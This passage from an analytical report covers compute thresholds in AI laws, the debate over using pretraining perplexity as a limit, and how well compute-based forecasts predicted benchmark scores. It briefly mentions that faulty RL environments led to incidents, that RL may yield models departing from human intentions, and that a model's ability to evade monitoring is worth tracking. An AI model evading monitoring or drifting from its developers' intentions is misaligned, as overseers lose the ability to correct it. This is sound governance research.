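| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, RL and other material changes |
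| EU AI Act and the 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Work meant to improve the model before release, including synthetic data generation |
| Proposal by MIRI's governance team | 10^22 for oversight, 10^24 for a ban | Training runs |
| The same proposal's separate limit | 10^23 for a ban | Post-training runs |

California and the EU both add pretraining and post-training compute, and neither counts the inference people use after release. The EU rule explicitly includes compute used to generate synthetic data, while California's definition doesn't mention it. On a plain reading, the EU rule also covers compute used to generate discarded RL answers, since generating them is part of improving the model.

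The EU guidelines also say that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor's Composer 2.5 would easily exceed that threshold. R1's reasoning training would have fallen far short of it if another company had done it on DeepSeek's base model, even though the training raised the AIME score from 16% to 80%.

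A separate limit on post-training, like the one in the MIRI proposal, suits such cases better because it would apply even to small additions to a very large base. But the limit of 10^23 FLOP is still high compared with what R1 needed, and whether R1 exceeds it depends on how an inspector counts. Multiplying R1's 147,000 GPU-hours by the arithmetic its chips did per hour in pretraining gives about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the limit. Estimating the arithmetic from tokens gives between 1 and 3 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the limit.

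People also disagree about which current models the thresholds would cover. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He argued that it could burden smaller developers, and he put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

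Anthropic's figures are much lower. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the company disclosed in December that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. A reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Even so, many recent Claude models would be at or below California's threshold. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters could miss capable models for the same reason.

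### Ord's case against training thresholds

Ord argues that inference could undermine these thresholds in two ways. First, a developer could keep training compute below the limit and make up the difference with more inference. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27.

Ruiloba Portilla replies that the returns to inference diminish and eventually level off, so each amount of training compute has a maximum score that only more training can raise. The exchange rate alone offers much less protection. Making up for three orders of magnitude of training would take the following increases in inference, if the same rate held throughout:

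- about 16,000-fold at the stated rate of 1.4
- about 3,000-fold at the 1.2 that the token counts imply
- about 90-fold in FLOP if the larger model has 3.2 times the active parameters for each tenfold increase in training

Even the largest increase could be practical for a few important questions. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, 16,000 times the compute of a 10,000-token answer is about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of its pretraining compute. The reply therefore holds only if scores level off before a model reaches the higher capability. They did in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, but the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, and the analysis excluded repeated sampling. In AISI's tests, newer models also improved at budgets where older ones had stopped improving.

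Ord's second argument is that developers could use long inference to produce better training data, train a model of similar size on it, and repeat with the improved model. DeepSeek did something like one round of this for R1. Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss because the necessary conditions are in place, though the data don't show whether any developer is running a repeated loop. Relative to the Chinchilla optimum, models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's index has fallen at a median rate of 73-fold a year. That rate is very uncertain, because averaging the same trends another way and leaving out one extreme case gives 27-fold.

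A threshold could still cover this loop if the rules counted data generation as training, as the EU's rules do. Regulators would then need records of which inference produced training data and which served users.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Another approach is to measure what pretraining achieved instead of how much compute it used. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this in November. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare the perplexity of their base models, which is another way of expressing loss:

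perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further major capabilities as loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

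OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

Loss has an advantage over compute because it also reflects better data and training methods. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. In the chess experiments, loss was also an excellent predictor of scores after RL, but all those models were trained with the same RL recipe.

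Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's loss curve and called loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan objected to using it as a limit, first because loss doesn't reflect RL. The comparisons below come from two accounts of Kaplan's article, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The scores are on a general capability scale with values close to those of Epoch AI's index.

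| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. The similar losses are also consistent with OpenAI having built GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on much the same base model, though different base models can have equal losses.

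Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on text containing Z because it would assign zero probability to something that occurs. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would find it harder to decide whether an unusual training objective or tokenizer was a legitimate choice.

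Differences between tokenizers make losses per token hard to compare, even when nobody is cheating. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,350, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.52. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference if both companies used the same test text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test set.

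The third objection is that companies that can't improve pretraining may put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a perplexity limit as a first step, but warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods and could use them all at once if the limit were lifted.

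Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, so the disagreement is largely about what to measure in addition to perplexity. Kaplan suggests tracking the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would capture gains from RL. But a developer can measure a finished model's abilities only after training it, whereas compute can be calculated, and loss forecast from smaller runs, before training starts.

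## Whether earlier compute-based forecasts missed the gains

A forecast of benchmark scores from compute can go wrong in three ways. The curve relating compute to scores may give the wrong score for a model whose pretraining compute is known. The curve may be right but the predicted date wrong, because compute grew faster or slower than the forecaster expected. Or the forecast may omit something else that affects scores, which causes little error until developers begin to change it.

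Suppose a forecaster's curve gives a benchmark score of 50% at 10^25 FLOP of pretraining compute, and the forecaster expects a model trained with that much compute in 2025. If an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 35%, the curve is wrong. If nobody trains such a model until 2027, only the date is wrong. If the model scores 50% with short answers and 70% after long reasoning, the curve still holds for short answers, but it needs inference compute as a second input to predict the higher score. Comparing the forecast with the best score of 2025 would not distinguish these three cases.

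### What Owen and Ruan predicted

*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) predicted scores directly from training compute, using models from several developers. When extrapolated to ten times as much compute, its predictions were off by an average of 6 points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. The 18-point error is larger than the gain on GPQA Diamond from a tenfold increase in compute. Compute-based forecasts for single tests were therefore imprecise well before o1.

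Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to get around the differences between developers. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 77 open base models on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.
2. Reduce each model's scores to three numbers, each a weighted combination of the eight. These capture about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a measure of general ability, captures nearly 80% by itself.
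3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on a harder test from the three numbers.

Within each family of models, the general measure rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The same amount of compute produced different levels of ability in different families, so a single curve for all of them works poorly.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used for Llama 2 7B, and tested them on the 30 larger ones. The curves predicted scores well even on tasks where small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. On two tests of AI agents, a similar fit to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's score.

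"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its formulas in May 2024 and later tested them against 20 newer models. The predictions held up well, even though the largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, had about 450 times the compute of Llama 2 7B. The test covered models released by 1 September 2024, so it did not include o1, which OpenAI announced eleven days later.

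This success is weaker evidence that compute predicts scores than it seems, because the formulas start from a model's scores on other benchmarks. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would first have to estimate those scores from compute. The formulas could also miss the effect of reasoning training. R1 beat V3 by 2 points on MMLU but by 41 on AIME 2024. If the two models' scores on the other input benchmarks were as close as their MMLU scores, the method would predict nearly the same AIME score for both. Ruan and colleagues tested simple prompting methods and left heavier use of inference compute to future work, so they had identified this gap before o1 came out.

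### Predictions within a single training recipe

If the problem is that developers train their models differently, compute should predict scores better when the recipe stays the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested this at Apple with 130 pretraining runs of up to 17 billion parameters. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they used the formula

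−log(score) = A ÷ C^α

where C is pretraining compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the score. A score of 50% then rises to 71%, and to 84% after another tenfold increase.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks the average error was 2 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the formula can't predict when models will begin to succeed on a hard test. The largest run had only about an eightieth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute.

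The same experiments show how a forecaster could add a missing variable. For coding tests, Krajewski and colleagues added the number of attempts, k, and let its effect depend on pretraining compute. They fitted this version to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts, and its average error on the remaining results was 2.8 points. As with the Pythia models, extra attempts helped more when the model had more pretraining. The same principle applies to long chains of thought, though they would need a different term.

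Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a straight line after a standard transformation of pretraining loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) came close to a straight line. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much, or showed no trend.

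Small changes to an experiment could also change the result. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, showed an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another, where the questions had more answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

The 39% figure probably understates how often scores are predictable. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, though many benchmarks can be expected to follow an S-curve. They also predict scores from loss, whereas Krajewski and colleagues predict scores directly from compute and argue that going through loss adds a second source of error. Even so, the two studies suggest that a forecaster should check whether a formula works on each benchmark separately.

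### A boundary fitted to thousands of models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a curve stays accurate as training methods change, whereas the studies above tested whether it extends to larger models. Their data cover about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. They took results for about 5,000 of these from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025, and tested the rest themselves with the same procedure.

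A benchmark's capability boundary is the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. The estimated boundary for each benchmark follows the usual S-shaped curve.

The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up towards the best models. The highest score tends to rise just because people release more models, and one strange result can distort it, which are drawbacks of the simpler method of drawing a curve through the highest scores. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%.

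Zhang and colleagues then divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first running through June 2024 and the other three covering the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the boundary in one period and checked it in the next.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Result in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Some drift |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70% | Stable |
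| MMLU-Pro | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | 54% | Boundary kept rising |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | 42% | Stable |

"Stable" here means a coverage error within 2 percentage points. If the boundary is right, 98% of the newer models should score at or below it, and the coverage error is the difference between the actual share and 98%. A boundary therefore counts as stable even if 4% of the newer models score above it, twice the expected share, or if none do.

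Across all six tests, the S-curve's average coverage error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a forecast that ignores compute and predicts a single fixed score. The S-curve's average penalty was also about 21% lower. Compute therefore improved the predictions, but a fair part of their accuracy came from top scores changing little between periods.

These checks test predictions only one period ahead, and only for amounts of compute that appear in both periods. They show that several curves still predicted scores well a few months later, but not that a curve from 2024 would predict the scores of a much larger model in 2026.

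A boundary on post-trained scores is less specific than a prediction for a particular model, since most models fall below it, some by a long way. But the boundary rose consistently with compute, while base models' scores often fell from one model to a larger one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute better predicts what a base model can achieve after post-training than its score beforehand. Part of the difference may arise because the best score among many post-trained versions is less noisy than a single base model's score.

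### How far the mathematics boundary moved

In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues estimated how the boundary depends on a model's parameter count and release date. Between the earliest and latest dates in the dataset, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

This fit shows a rise on MMLU-Pro, while the result above was stable at fixed compute. This fit holds only the number of parameters constant, and developers now train small models on far more text. Qwen3-8B, for instance, had about 20 times the pretraining compute of Llama 2 7B. Higher compute could therefore explain much of the rise on MMLU-Pro, but it can't fully explain the improvement on MATH Level 5, where the boundary also rose at fixed compute.

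Pretraining still mattered for mathematics. On both tests, extra parameters raised the boundary more in the later period than in the earlier one, measured by the odds of a correct answer. Among the models Zhang and colleagues tested themselves, the MATH boundary rose mainly at high pretraining compute, with little sign of a rise at low compute. This resembles the chess experiments, in which models with more pretraining gained more from RL.

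The evidence that compute predicts scores is weaker for closed models. When Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to leading models with known or estimated compute, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, but MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME scores did not. The sample was much smaller than the open leaderboard, and many of the strongest closed models have no compute estimate, so the absence of a pattern is weak evidence. It does agree with the open-model results, where the main failure was also in mathematics.

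### Why the other tests stayed stable

Zhang and colleagues describe the stable tests as mostly tests of knowledge, which depends on scale. That description fits MMLU-Pro and perhaps GPQA, but less so BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, which both involve a good deal of reasoning.

The leaderboard's scoring method may explain more. On the four stable tests, it appears to have taken whichever listed answer the model gave the highest probability. The model writes nothing under this method, so it can't reason before answering. MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two tests whose boundaries moved, require written answers. This explanation is tentative because Zhang and colleagues don't describe how the leaderboard scored each test.

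Scores from written answers support it. At 10^24 FLOP, the GPQA boundary that only 2% of models should exceed is 42%. Qwen3-4B, with slightly less pretraining compute, scored almost exactly 42% on GPQA Diamond with thinking off and 56% with it on. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 3.1-8B scored 49% with slightly more compute than 10^24 FLOP, and Qwen3-30B scored 66% with about two-thirds of 10^24 FLOP. All three reasoning results are well above the boundary.

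The comparison is inexact because GPQA Diamond is a subset of the full question set, and the leaderboard may have used a different subset. Reasoning also doesn't account for the whole gap, since Qwen3-30B scored 55% even with thinking off.

Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families with the leaderboard's procedure, including about 90 built on Qwen3-4B's base. Except on MATH Level 5, the old boundaries still roughly matched the highest scores that models reached. A model family can therefore stay below the old GPQA boundary under one procedure and exceed it by 14 points under another. If the scoring explanation is right, the stable boundaries reflect what models can answer immediately and provide little information about how well the same models do when they can reason first.

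### Practice for the test

Models can also beat an old compute trend because their developers prepared them better for the kind of test used. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from leaking the questions, since a model that has seen many multiple-choice questions will do better on MMLU even if none of them came from MMLU.

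They compared 56 base models using the formula

score = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where c is the compute at which scores first rise above chance, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The constant θ is therefore the advantage of newer models at equal pretraining compute. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same task data before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, repeating each set three times. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and afterwards the two groups did not differ significantly. Among the older models alone, this training produced a gap between trained and untrained versions much like the original gap between newer and older models.

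Another experiment used the same questions from two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, in two formats. Newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by its probability as a continuation of the question. A large gap appeared when they listed the options and asked the model to choose a letter, as MMLU does. Leaked questions are therefore an unlikely cause of the gap. Practice with the multiple-choice format removed this gap too.

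Compute also predicted scores better after every model had received the same practice. Among the older models, a linear fit on the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after 64,000 examples. Similarly, in the chess study, pretraining loss predicted scores better after every model had received the same RL training than before it.

These results weaken the case that older forecasts were wrong about compute itself. A trend fitted to models that haven't practiced for a benchmark will underestimate the scores of models that have, even if pretraining works as before. However, the models tested date from 2022 to 2024, so the experiment can't show how much of the later improvement in mathematics comes from such practice. RL on problems with checkable answers is arguably a very thorough form of it. But the ability to work through difficult problems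 is useful, so the gain is real even if it comes from practice.

Leaked questions could inflate mathematics scores as well. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by predicting each model's AIME 2025 score from its MATH-500 score. Models released after the contest, which could have been trained on its questions, scored slightly higher than predicted. The difference was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.15, with 90 models), but modest inflation remains possible.

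### Forecasts for a date

Forecasts of the score at a given date had mixed results. On Epoch AI's capability index, the trend for ordinary models would have reached about 138 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. A forecast that extended this trend would have been about 12 points too low, equal to two years of progress at the old rate.

A forecast for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was too high. In February 2025, forecasters predicted that the best AI agents would score 87% by the beginning of 2026. They warned that this might be too low because their method ignored recent advances in the use of inference compute. By December 2025, the best score was about 81%.

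A forecast that leaves out an important variable isn't necessarily too low. A trend over time includes the effects of everything developers were already improving, and other errors can offset the omission. So a correct forecast for a given date is poor evidence that the forecaster understood how compute affects benchmark scores.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of the older trend

GPT-4.5 is the best available test of whether more pretraining compute still raised benchmark scores as it had before. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as a non-reasoning model, and Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with ten times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. Many people found it disappointing compared with reasoning models, but the older trend did not cover them.

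OpenAI reported a score of about 71% on GPQA Diamond. The predicted score depends on the starting model. The table uses the two slopes from earlier, 12 and 17 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Starting model | Its score | Increase in compute to GPT-4.5 | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 33% | 18-fold | 48–54% |
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 51% | 10-fold | 63–68% |
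| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 59% | 115-fold | 84–94% |

Llama 3.1-405B is probably the fairest starting point because it came out only seven months before GPT-4.5 and was the best model with a compute estimate in Epoch AI's original results. GPT-4.5 did slightly better than predicted from that starting point. It did much better than predicted from GPT-4, which isn't surprising after 20 months of improvement in data and methods.

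GPT-4.5 looks weak only against the prediction from DeepSeek-V3. That prediction extends a straight line into the range where scores normally start to level off, and V3's training also included reasoning data. Still, the comparison shows how much a newer training recipe can change the score expected from a given amount of compute.

GPT-4.5 also fits the trend over time on Epoch AI's index. The trend for ordinary models would have been at about 135 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, which is within the range that Epoch AI gave for ordinary models two months earlier. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, as expected with more pretraining.

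None of this suggests that pretraining had stopped improving GPQA Diamond scores or general ability, but reasoning training had become another way to raise scores. R1 also scored about 71% on GPQA Diamond, with less than a hundredth of GPT-4.5's training compute. On AIME 2024, OpenAI reported about 37% for GPT-4.5, slightly below V3's 39% and less than half of R1's 80%.
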